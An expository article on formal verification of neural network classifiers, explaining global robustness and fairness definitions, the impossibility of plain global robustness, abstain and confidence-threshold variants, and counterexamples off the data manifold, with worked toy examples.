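# Global robustness and fairness of classifiers, and counterexamples outside the data manifold

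## Classifiers, verifiers and the data manifold

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it may label a scanned digit as one of the numbers 0 to 9, or a loan applicant as a "good risk" or "bad risk". Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using constants learned from examples. Testing a network on new examples shows how often it is right on inputs of that kind, but guarantees nothing about an input that wasn't tested. A change too small for a person to notice can flip the predicted class.

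Global robustness and global fairness are guarantees about every input a classifier can accept. These inputs usually form a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each feature. Global robustness constrains the predictions for every pair of nearby inputs in the box. Global fairness requires that two inputs get the same class if they differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, and are otherwise the same or nearly so. Verifiers are programs that can prove such conditions for small networks, or else return a pair of inputs that violates them. The box contains far more inputs than occur in the real world, so the pair may be two images of grey static or two people who could not exist. Researchers disagree about how much such violations matter.

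### Scores, confidence and the decision boundary

A neural network classifier takes in a feature vector, which is just a list of numbers: the brightness of each pixel, or an applicant's age, income and debts. From these it computes one raw score per class, z₁ to zₙ. A last step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

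The predicted class is the one with the largest value. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines the confidence of the prediction as that value.

A hypothetical loan classifier uses two features, income x₁ and existing debt x₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its scores are 4x₁ + x₂ for "good risk" and 5x₂ for "bad risk". An applicant at (0.60, 0.35) scores 2.75 for "good risk" and 1.75 for "bad risk". The difference is 1, so the classifier predicts "good risk" with confidence e/(e + 1), about 0.73. A second applicant, at (0.50, 0.45), scores 2.45 and 2.25, so the prediction is also "good risk", but with a confidence of only about 0.55.

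The two scores are equal wherever income equals debt. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The confidence there is exactly one half with two classes and at most one half with more, because two classes share the top value.

Confidence in this sense measures the gap between scores, not how often the network is right or how similar the input is to the training data. The toy classifier is most confident of "good" at the corner of its box where income is 1 and debt is 0. Its confidence there is 0.98, whether or not the training data included such an applicant.

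### Local robustness, and how far it reaches

The property that verifiers check most often concerns one known input at a time. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

The bars denote a measure of distance. A common choice is the largest change in any single feature, which makes the set of permitted x′ a small box around x. In the loan example, the worst case for the first applicant within that box is that income falls by ε and debt rises by ε. The gap between the scores is 4(x₁ − x₂), so it shrinks from 1 to 1 − 8ε, and the classifier is locally robust at this applicant for every ε below 0.125. For the second applicant the limit is 0.025. A valid proof of local robustness at the first applicant with ε = 0.1 gives no information about the second.

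Researchers usually run such proofs over a test set and report the share that succeeds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical case, a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. The network classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. For 66.04%, the verifier also proved that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 of the brightness range does not alter the answer. The verifier reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on another 6.58%.

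If the next photograph comes from the same source as the test set, 66% is a fair estimate of the chance that a similar proof would succeed for it. This estimate applies only to that source, and for an input unlike anything in the test set there is neither a proof nor a sample to reason from. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) argue that local properties cover the input space only sparsely, and that a network in use is very likely to receive inputs that are not close to any known input.

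The ε-boxes around test images cover almost none of the input space. For 28-by-28 grey images, with each of the 784 pixels running from 0 to 1, and a generous ε of 0.1, the box around one image has sides of at most 0.2. It therefore fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, or roughly 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Ten thousand such boxes fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴.

Extending the condition to every pair of inputs closes this gap in theory, but no useful classifier can satisfy the unmodified condition, because some pairs always lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Volume is also a questionable measure, because almost all of the input box is noise.

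### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have for every input in the set. For robustness, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines h(x) as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, and the task is to show that h(x) > 0 for every x in the set. The verifier either proves that the property holds (the proof is called a certificate), returns a counterexample, which is an input from the set with h(x) ≤ 0, or gives up, typically because time ran out.

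No program can try every input, since there are infinitely many, or astronomically many on a real computer. The leading tools instead pass whole ranges of values through the network and compute bounds on its output scores. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and computes bounds for each.

The loan example shows both steps. With ε = 0.11, the first applicant's income ranges from 0.49 to 0.71 and debt from 0.24 to 0.46. The "good" score is then at least 4 × 0.49 + 0.24 = 2.20, and the "bad" score is at most 5 × 0.46 = 2.30. The ranges overlap, so these bounds don't prove the property, although it is true. One cut in the debt range, at 0.35, is enough to prove it. In the lower half, the "good" score is at least 2.20 and the "bad" score at most 1.75. In the upper half, these bounds are 2.31 and 2.30, so the "good" score is higher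 in both halves.

Verifying a real network can take a great many steps. A benchmark by Edoardo Manino in the 2026 competition illustrates why. It translates formulas of propositional logic into small networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a well-known hard problem, and a verifier that can always determine whether a network has a counterexample must be able to solve it.

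*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and as complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete. (Boetius and Leue instead use "soundness" for both directions of correctness and "completeness" to mean that the verifier always finishes.) Achieving both soundness and completeness takes time. Complete verifiers struggle with large networks because their running time grows exponentially, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains, while incomplete ones lose precision and fail to prove some true properties.

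The best tools now do well on the competition's own benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Most of the benchmarks, though, concern small regions around data points or only part of the input space. Some tasks cover an entire input space, but the set built for this purpose has inputs of only two to six dimensions.

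A verifier that is sound in theory can still give wrong results if its code has bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted eight of the thirteen competing tools that returned at least one wrong result or failed to back up a reported violation. The winner did so once, and a newcomer with a last-minute bug did so 955 times. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, which is a reasonable penalty for a false proof.

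False proofs are also harder to catch than false counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, while proofs from most current tools have to be taken on trust. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, placed where the usual quick searches would miss them. Running verifiers on these networks exposed bugs in three established tools, including α,β-CROWN. Even a correct proof applies only to the network as computed with exact real numbers, and Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently when a computer rounds the arithmetic.

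### Two ways for a counterexample to disappoint

In the loan example before the cut, the bounds allowed a "good" score of 2.20 and a "bad" score of 2.30, which looks like a violation. A tool working only from those bounds might report the applicant at (0.49, 0.46) as a counterexample. But the actual classifier gives that applicant scores of 2.42 and 2.30, which is still "good". The apparent violation required the same applicant's debt to be 0.24 in one score and 0.46 in the other. A spurious counterexample like this one results from the verifier's approximation and disappears when someone runs the real network.

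The competition's organisers check every reported violation, since doing so is simple. They run the submitted input through the real network in a fixed software environment and check the output. For 2026 they also stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted set, because a property can hold on that set and fail just outside it. Some doubt remains for inputs very close to the decision boundary, where rounding can determine the class.

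An off-manifold counterexample passes this test. The network does give the two inputs different classes, so the verifier has made no mistake. But the inputs rarely or never occur in the real world, like the noise-only images that Boetius and Leue mention under the older name of "rubbish class" inputs. Re-running the network cannot reveal this, because recognising an off-manifold counterexample requires knowing where real inputs lie, and the network's weights do not directly record that.

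### The data manifold

A 28-by-28 grid filled with random shades of grey looks like static, and one could generate such grids for a lifetime without producing a legible 7. Handwritten digits occupy a tiny, highly organised part of the 784-dimensional box of possible images. Changing a few properties, such as the slant of the writing or the thickness of the pen, moves an image around within that part.

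A manifold is a smooth shape that looks flat from close up. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines a manifold of intrinsic dimension d as one that sits inside a space with many more dimensions, but where d coordinates are enough to describe any small patch. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real high-dimensional data lie on or near such a manifold.

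The conjecture is true by construction for some artificial images. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses a collection of 64-by-64 pictures of a square, an ellipse and a heart. Its designers let each shape vary only in size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position, so the pictures of each shape form a four-dimensional manifold in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

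In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that real images, such as handwritten digits, lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one per class. They point out that one can probably deform any handwritten 2 into any other 2 without leaving the 2s, but that deforming a 2 into an 8 is likely to pass through shapes that are neither. As evidence, they found that using one image generator per class mostly produced better images than using a single generator for all classes with the same computing budget.

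Their paper also defines a closely related term, support. The support of a probability distribution is the smallest closed set that has probability 1, or loosely, the region where data can occur. For tables, "support" is often a more natural word than "manifold", because a table mixes numbers with categories and need not form a smooth surface. For example, the German Credit data that Athavale and colleagues use describes 1,000 people who asked a bank for credit, each labelled a good or bad risk. Suppose such a table has one column for age and another for years in the present job. An age of 19 and thirty years with one employer are each ordinary, but no row can contain both, yet the box that a verifier searches includes the combination. A 60-year-old in a first job, by contrast, is rare but possible.

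That last case shows why support alone is an awkward criterion. It separates possible data from impossible data but ignores how rare the possible data are. Measurement noise makes this problem worse. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux model realistic data as points on a manifold plus a little Gaussian noise in every direction. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so under that model the support is the whole space and excludes nothing. In practice, "off the manifold" has to mean "less probable than some threshold", and someone has to choose that threshold.

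No one can write the manifold down either. Koulakis and Seibold note that for realistic data, the process that generates the data is unknown and even the dimension is uncertain. For handwritten digits, the estimates in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) run from 66 to 120 dimensions, depending on the digit. Such estimates can be unreliable. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added noise to points from a shape of known dimension, all eight estimation methods they compared became less accurate. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that common estimators greatly underestimate the dimension when it is high, and describe the manifold hypothesis itself as still under debate.

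More data would not entirely remove the problem. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, proves that under stated conditions, repeated noisy measurements can certify a smooth shape near the true support, but does not infer from this approximation that the data lie exactly on a manifold. A proof meant to cover only realistic inputs therefore has to cover an approximation of that set instead.

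## What it means to be robust on every input

The most direct way to extend local robustness is to require it of every input at once. A classifier f is then globally robust, for a distance ε, if

for all x and x′ in the input space with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

A counterexample to local robustness is a single input, because it is compared with a nearby input whose class is already known. Global robustness fixes neither input in advance, so a counterexample must be a pair of inputs, as Boetius and Leue point out. This makes global robustness a 2-safety property, meaning that it takes two runs of the system to show a violation.

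*Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) gives this definition and calls it "almost impossible" to meet, because most networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Better training can't help, because on an ordinary input space only a classifier that puts every input in the same class satisfies the definition.

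### Why only constant classifiers satisfy the plain definition

Suppose a classifier satisfies the definition for some ε, however small, and yet gives two inputs a and b different classes. The input space is a box, so the straight line from a to b lies inside it. Divide that line into n equal steps, with n large enough that each step is no longer than ε. The points along the way are

pₖ = a + (k/n)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, n.

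Each point is within ε of the next, so by the definition p₁ has the same class as p₀, p₂ has the same class as p₁, and so on to pₙ. Since p₀ is a and pₙ is b, a and b have the same class, which is a contradiction.

In the loan example, the applicant at (0.60, 0.35) is a "good risk" and the one at (0.35, 0.60) is a "bad risk". With ε = 0.1, three steps are enough to get from the first to the second, through (0.52, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.52). The two middle applicants get different classes, so they are the counterexample.

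The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies equally to a lookup table or a human loan officer. Making ε smaller only adds steps. The proof also works for digital images, which have a finite number of brightness levels. With 256 levels per pixel and ε equal to one level, at most 255 steps lead from any image to any other.

The same idea makes violations easy to find. A search can start with two inputs that have different classes, run the network on the point halfway between them, keep a half whose ends still have different classes, and repeat. If the inputs start one unit apart and ε is 0.001, ten runs produce a counterexample without a verifier.

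The proof works for any connected input space, not only a box. Any input that can't be reached from a in steps of at most ε is more than ε away from every input that can. If such inputs existed, the space would split into at least two separate pieces.

### Input spaces with gaps

The proof fails when the pieces are separate. Suppose a feature can lie between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 1, but not in the gap between them. With ε = 0.1, no walk crosses the gap, so a classifier can label everything below it "bad" and everything above it "good" without violating the definition. The walk still works within each piece, so all inputs in a piece must get the same class.

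Categorical features, such as whether an applicant owns a home, create gaps of this kind. In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues set the distance between two values of such a feature to 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. With a tolerance below 1, a homeowner and a tenant are never "nearby", however similar their finances. The paper describes two earlier verifiers, one by Khedr and Shoukry and one by Biswas and Rajan, that divide the input space along categorical features to avoid comparing inputs across a decision boundary. The class can then depend only on the categories, so no change in income or debt could turn a "bad risk" into a "good risk", which rules out any sensible loan classifier. According to Athavale and colleagues, this is why the two verifiers handle fairness but not robustness.

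The other repairs keep the whole box and weaken the condition instead. A tiny classifier from a proof in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) makes them easy to compare. It takes any real number x and scores class A as x and class B as 0, so it predicts A when x is at least 0 and B otherwise. Every comparison below uses ε = 1.5 and the inputs 1.1 and −0.4. These inputs are exactly 1.5 apart and have different classes, so they violate the plain definition.

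### Limiting how far the scores may move

The oldest of these repairs drops the requirement that the classes agree and limits the change in the scores. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network globally robust in a region D if

for all x and x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, |zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(x′)| < β for every class i.

Here zᵢ is the network's output for class i and β is the largest change the user will tolerate. The same team introduced the idea earlier that year in *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that presented their verifier. They prefer it to local robustness because one statement covers infinitely many inputs, and because it makes sense near a decision boundary, where two nearby inputs may have different classes as long as their scores are similar.

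In the running example, the score for A changes by exactly the distance between the inputs, and the score for B never changes. Therefore, at ε = 1.5 the property holds for every β above 1.5, and the pair 1.1 and −0.4 is not a violation.

The answer depends heavily on β, and the definition doesn't include a way to choose it. Katz and colleagues tested a local version of the property on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They fixed the input distance at 0.018 and tried five arbitrary inputs. The network was robust at three of them with a tolerance of 0.01, at four with 0.02, and at all five with 0.03.

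Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that people want a classifier's class to stay the same, which a bound on the outputs doesn't capture. A winning score that climbs from 50 to 60 can break the bound without changing the class. The bound does still guarantee the class for some inputs. If no score moves by as much as β, a class that leads all others by 2β stays ahead, because the winner loses less than β and any rival gains less than β. In the running example, this means the class can't change for inputs with a lead of a little over 3. For class A, a lead of 1.5 is enough, since the score for B doesn't change.

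The definition suits networks whose outputs are themselves meaningful quantities. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, applying it to one output at a time over a box of inputs. They give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different control actions.

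A close relative makes the permitted change proportional to the distance:

|zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(x′)| ≤ Kᵢ ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The smallest Kᵢ for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of the score, its steepest rate of change anywhere. In the running example, it is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that a classifier's final decision cannot satisfy this condition unless it is constant, because an arbitrarily small change in input can change the class at the boundary. Researchers call a classifier Lipschitz when its scores satisfy the condition.

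### Letting the classifier abstain

If the trouble lies at the decision boundary, the classifier could decline to answer there. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class, written ⊥, for inputs on which the classifier abstains. Their version of global robustness is

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, either class(x) = class(x′), or at least one of the two is ⊥.

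A series of steps can now lead from one class to another, but only through a region labeled ⊥ that is too wide to cross in a single step.

They also give a rule for deciding when to abstain, which guarantees the property without a separate verifier. Let j be the class with the highest score at x, and let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each score. For a chosen radius r, the score of the abstain class is

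z⊥(x) = the largest value of zᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r over all classes i other than j.

The classifier abstains unless zⱼ is higher than this. If the input moves by up to r, the winning score can fall by at most Kⱼr and the score of rival i can rise by at most Kᵢr. The rule adds both amounts to the rival's score before comparing it with zⱼ. If class j still wins, the original network assigns class j to every input within r of x, so it is locally robust at x with radius r.

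Building the network with r = ε/2 is enough to make it globally robust for a distance ε. Suppose two inputs at most ε apart received different classes and neither was ⊥. The point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of both, so the network without its abstain class would have to give this midpoint both classes, which is impossible.

For the running example with ε = 1.5, the radius is 0.75. At a positive x, the abstain score is 0 + (0 + 1) × 0.75 = 0.75, so the classifier predicts A only when x is above 0.75. By the same calculation, it predicts B only when x is below −0.75. It abstains in the band between, which has width 1.5. The pair 1.1 and −0.4 now has the classes A and ⊥, which the definition permits.

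A classifier that answers ⊥ to everything also satisfies the definition. Leino and colleagues acknowledge this and say that, ideally, only inputs off the data manifold would get ⊥. They measure how close a network comes to this ideal by the share of test inputs it classifies correctly without abstaining. On scanned digits, with r = 0.3 in straight-line (Euclidean) distance, one network reached 95.7%, against 99.0% when they ignored the abstain class. With r = 1.58, the figures were 62.8% and 97.0%. At the larger radius, the network abstained on about a third of the ordinary digits it would otherwise have got right, so it did not reserve ⊥ for inputs off the manifold.

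These results required special training. To bound the Lipschitz constant, Leino and colleagues multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input. This bound is valid but often very loose. For a conventionally trained network on small colour photographs, it was around ten million, which would make the classifier abstain practically everywhere. For a network trained with the abstain class, it was 15.8. They also prove that one global constant can, in principle, certify as much as separate local constants. For any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify, some classifier makes the same predictions on those inputs and has a global constant small enough to certify them all. They concede that training may not find that classifier.

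Abstaining protects against instability but not against error. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a study of classifiers built from decision trees, raises the more practical objection that the definition is not useful for the many existing classifiers that have no abstain class.

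### Finding the smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave the classifier as it is and ask which of its predictions are safe. They measure the margin of a class c:

m_c(x) = z_c(x) − the largest zᵢ(x) over all classes i other than c.

(They call this quantity "class confidence", but it is a difference between raw scores and not a softmax probability.) A classifier is δ-globally robust for class c if

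for every x with m_c(x) ≥ δ, and every permitted alteration x′ of x, class(f(x′)) = c.

They look for the smallest δ for which the property holds, instead of fixing δ in advance. A user can then trust every prediction of class c whose margin is at least that large. In the running example, moving the input by up to 1.5 can overturn a prediction of A exactly when x is below 1.5. The margin of A is x, so the smallest safe margin is 1.5. The input 1.1 has a smaller margin, so the pair 1.1 and −0.4 doesn't count as a violation, but the prediction at 1.1 also has no guarantee of robustness.

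The permitted alterations can be a change in brightness, a shift of the whole image or a blacked-out patch, as well as small changes to every feature. For one digit classifier, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen computed the exact margin above which blacking out a 3-by-3 square in the centre never turns a predicted 2 into a 3. This result covers a single pair of classes because it uses their targeted version of robustness, which is meant for cases where some mistakes matter more than others. For example, a designer might accept an altered picture of a dog being classified as a cat, but not as a truck.

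### Confidence thresholds, one-sided and two-sided

Athavale and colleagues' 2024 definition also exempts uncertain predictions, but it measures certainty by the softmax confidence. They took the idea from *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), which defines six global properties for classifiers used in computer security and trains classifiers to satisfy them. For a threshold κ, the 2024 definition requires that

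for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ, class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

The paper allows a separate tolerance for each feature. The definition includes a confidence threshold because confidence should be low near a decision boundary, so a well-behaved network makes no confident predictions there that a small change could reverse. The threshold applies to only one of the two inputs. If the network confidently classifies one applicant as a "good risk", it must not classify any applicant within ε as a "bad risk", regardless of its confidence in the second prediction.

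In the running example, the confidence in class A at a positive x is eˣ/(eˣ + 1). With κ = 0.75, high confidence requires eˣ > 3, so it begins at ln 3, about 1.10, for class A and at about −1.10 for class B. The class changes at 0, which a step of up to about 1.10 from a high-confidence input cannot cross. The property therefore holds for every ε up to about 1.10 and fails for any larger ε. At ε = 1.5, the pair 1.1 and −0.4 is a counterexample, because the confidence at 1.1 is just above 0.75 and −0.4 belongs to class B.

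With two classes, a confidence threshold is equivalent to a margin threshold, and a confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a margin of ln 3. With more classes, the same margin can correspond to different confidences. If there are ten classes and nine of them tie for second place, a margin of ln 3 gives a confidence of only 0.25.

In 2026 Athavale and colleagues argued that the one-sided definition is often too strict. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60%. If the surrounding system sends every answer below 80% to a person, the second answer does no harm. Their new definition therefore applies the threshold to both inputs:

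for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(f(x)) > κ and conf(f(x′)) > κ, class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

A violation now requires two inputs within ε of each other, one confidently classified as A and the other confidently classified as B. In the running example, the confident regions begin at 1.10 and −1.10, so the property holds for every ε up to about 2.20. The pair 1.1 and −0.4 is no longer a counterexample at ε = 1.5, because the confidence at −0.4 is only about 0.60.

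Any network that satisfies the one-sided property also satisfies the two-sided one for the same ε and κ, but the pair shows that the reverse is false. The difference also affects what verifiers can prove. One of the 2026 test networks recognises a person's activity, such as walking or standing, from 561 sensor measurements. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, the authors' tool proved the two-sided property but timed out on the one-sided property. With a threshold of 0.6, it found a pair that violates even the two-sided property.

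### How the definitions compare

The two-sided threshold and the abstain class have the same form. If a classifier outputs ⊥ whenever its confidence is κ or less, the two-sided property requires two nearby inputs to get the same class unless at least one of them gets ⊥. This is exactly the condition that Leino and colleagues set. The threshold also answers the objection in *Beyond Robustness* for any classifier that reports a confidence, because it supplies the missing abstain class.

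The methods differ in how they decide where to abstain. Leino and colleagues derive the band from the Lipschitz constants, so it is wide enough by construction. If the user instead chooses a confidence threshold, a verifier has to check whether the resulting band is wide enough. In the running example, a threshold of 0.75 gives a band 2.20 wide, which is more than ε = 1.5 requires. The Lipschitz rule gives a band exactly 1.5 wide.

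| Definition | What counts as a violation (inputs within ε) | Running example at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Any two inputs with different classes | Violated, as for every ε above 0 |
| Bounded scores, Katz and colleagues | Two inputs for which some score differs by β or more | Holds for β above 1.5 |
| Abstain class, Leino and colleagues | Two inputs with different classes, neither of them ⊥ | Holds; abstains from −0.75 to 0.75 |
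| Smallest margin, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | An input with margin δ or more and an altered version with another class | Holds for class A from δ = 1.5 |
| One-sided threshold, Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | Two inputs with different classes, at least one above κ | Violated at κ = 0.75 by 1.1 and −0.4 |
| Two-sided threshold, Athavale and colleagues, 2026 | Two inputs with different classes, both above κ | Holds at κ = 0.75 |

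The impossibility proof shows why abstaining works. Removing the uncertain inputs divides the box into pieces, and if the pieces with different classes are more than ε apart, no walk connects them. The two-sided property requires only this gap. The one-sided property also requires a safety strip of width ε around every confident region, in which the class stays the same.

Two such strips cannot overlap, so the limit in the running example doubles from 1.10 to 2.20. If a point confidently classified as A and one confidently classified as B were at most 2ε apart, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would have to belong to both classes. On a box, then, a one-sided guarantee for ε gives a two-sided guarantee for 2ε. The converse fails when high confidence begins much closer to the boundary on one side than on the other. If those distances were 0.1 and 5, the two-sided property would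 hold up to 5.1 but the one-sided property only up to 0.1.

All of these definitions cover the entire input space, including inputs that never occur. *Beyond Robustness* calls this sound but overly conservative. As evidence, it cites the experiments in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* on stability, a property that requires similar predictions for any two inputs that differ only in certain features. In those experiments, only models trained specifically for stability verifiably had it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that their definition includes meaningless noise. They reply that meaningful inputs generally have no formal description, and that a guarantee for all inputs covers them anyway.

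### Thresholds that no input reaches

Exempting uncertain inputs can make the guarantee vacuous. If no input in the box has a confidence above κ, both threshold properties are true for every ε. For example, the loan classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.98, so at κ = 0.99 it is "globally robust" even for an ε as wide as the whole box.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, but replied that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway because it is miscalibrated, meaning its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Reducing that mismatch is a separate field of research. Their reply is somewhat convincing for networks that are nearly always right, but it doesn't cover hard problems. A well-calibrated network that is right 70% of the time has an average confidence of about 0.7, so a guarantee that starts at a confidence of 0.9 may apply to few inputs or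 none.

Their own result for the German Credit data illustrates the difficulty. The network classified 71% of applicants correctly, and the smallest threshold at which they could prove one-sided robustness was 0.75. They tested distances up to 1.0 and state that above this threshold the network is robust for all input distances. If this is literally true, the guarantee is vacuous, because no applicant in the box can be above 0.75. Once ε is as wide as the box, a single input above the threshold would force every other input into its class, but the network uses both classes, since the verifier found counterexamples at lower thresholds. If the box is wider than the distances they tested, this conclusion doesn't follow, and the guarantee may apply to some applicants.

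A threshold that is too low makes the property trivial in a different way. With two classes, every input except an exact tie has a confidence above 0.5, so at κ = 0.5 the one-sided property is in effect the same as the plain definition. The 2024 paper reports that two other two-class networks, one predicting income from census data and one predicting who passes the bar exam, are robust "for confidence values above 0.5". If that includes a threshold of exactly 0.5, the impossibility proof implies that each network gives the same answer throughout any connected piece of its input space. The guarantee may cover many inputs, so it is not vacuous, but a network that ignores its input would also satisfy it.

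The 2026 paper's tool, TwoSafe, offers a more direct safeguard. As it works through the input space region by region, it checks whether the centre of a region gives a confidence above the threshold. One such input proves that the condition can be met. The check succeeded on every benchmark except ACAS Xu. For that network, TwoSafe proved both properties at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.99, with a tolerance of 0.001, but it is unknown whether any input reaches those thresholds. The authors acknowledge this and say they kept the results because the benchmark is widely used and sufficiently complex.

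Finding one confident input is weak evidence that the guarantee is useful. Violating the two-sided property requires confident inputs in two different classes, so the property holds trivially if only one class ever exceeds the threshold. A stronger check would be to find a confident input in each class. It would also help to know the share of ordinary test inputs above the threshold, much as Leino and colleagues count the test inputs on which their networks do not abstain.

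Whether any input reaches a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect the decisions. If we restrict the running example to inputs between −10 and 10 and divide both scores by 100, every input keeps its class, but the highest confidence drops from above 0.99 to about 0.52, and both threshold properties at 0.75 become true for every ε. Under the Lipschitz rule, the classifier still abstains on the same inputs, because the division shrinks the constants along with the scores. The smallest safe margin for class A falls from 1.5 to 0.015, but the inputs that meet it are still exactly those from 1.5 upwards.

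## What it means to be fair on every input

A useful classifier can satisfy global fairness on every input when the two inputs being compared differ only in a sensitive attribute, whereas no useful classifier can satisfy plain global robustness everywhere on a box. For example, a loan classifier that ignores gender gives a woman and a man with identical finances the same answer, even when those finances lie right beside the decision boundary. Having a decision boundary therefore does not by itself cause fairness violations. A violation may still involve a person who could not exist, because changing only the sensitive attribute in a record can produce a combination of values that never occurs.

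### Similar people and similar outcomes

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced individual fairness in *Fairness through Awareness* (2012). Their principle is that similar people should receive similar treatment. Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi (2022), in *FETA*, summarise it as a bound on how far two people's outcomes may differ, given how similar the people are:

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

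Here d measures how different two people are, and D measures how different their outcomes are. The bound has the same form as the Lipschitz condition on a classifier's scores, but whoever applies the definition has to judge which differences between people matter for the decision and choose d accordingly. For example, a gap in income may justify different loan decisions, while a different first name does not.

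Verifiers use a cruder measure. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, count two people as similar if each feature differs by no more than a fixed tolerance for that feature, and they require the same class for every similar pair. The usual choice is to let the sensitive attribute change freely and to hold the other features fixed or nearly fixed. If a stands for the sensitive attribute and r for the rest of the record, a classifier is globally fair when

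for all x = (a, r) and x′ = (a′, r′) in the input space with a ≠ a′ and ‖r − r′‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

With ε = 0, this means that the predicted class depends on r alone.

A small hiring network from Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, shows what a violation looks like. Its inputs are an interview score i from 1 to 5, years of experience y from 0 to 5, and gender g, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. The network's output simplifies to

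0.4i + 0.1g + 0.24y − max(0, 0.7g + 0.4y − 0.2i),

and it recommends hiring anyone whose result is above 0. A woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets 0.12, so the network recommends her. A man with the same score and experience gets −0.48, so it rejects him. There are 30 combinations of interview score and experience, and the network violates fairness for six of them, each time by rejecting the man.

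Neither decision is unfair on its own, because a fair program could make either one. A program that hires everyone would hire the woman, and a program that hires no one would reject the man. Proving a violation therefore requires comparing two runs, which makes the sensitive-attribute condition a 2-safety property. Dwork's more general condition is also a 2-safety property, because it too limits the outcomes of two people taken together.

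### Why a tolerance changes the property

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, consider a fairness definition too weak if it compares only people whose other features are exactly equal. Two people of different race whose ages differ by five years may still deserve the same answer, so they also define a version that allows small differences in the non-sensitive features. They note that any network that passes with this tolerance also passes without it.

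The tolerance brings back the impossibility result for global robustness. Suppose the loan classifier ignores its gender column. It labels a woman with income 0.52 and debt 0.43 a "good risk" and a man with income 0.43 and debt 0.52 a "bad risk". Their finances are within 0.1 of each other, so with ε = 0.1 this pair violates fairness, although gender played no part in either decision.

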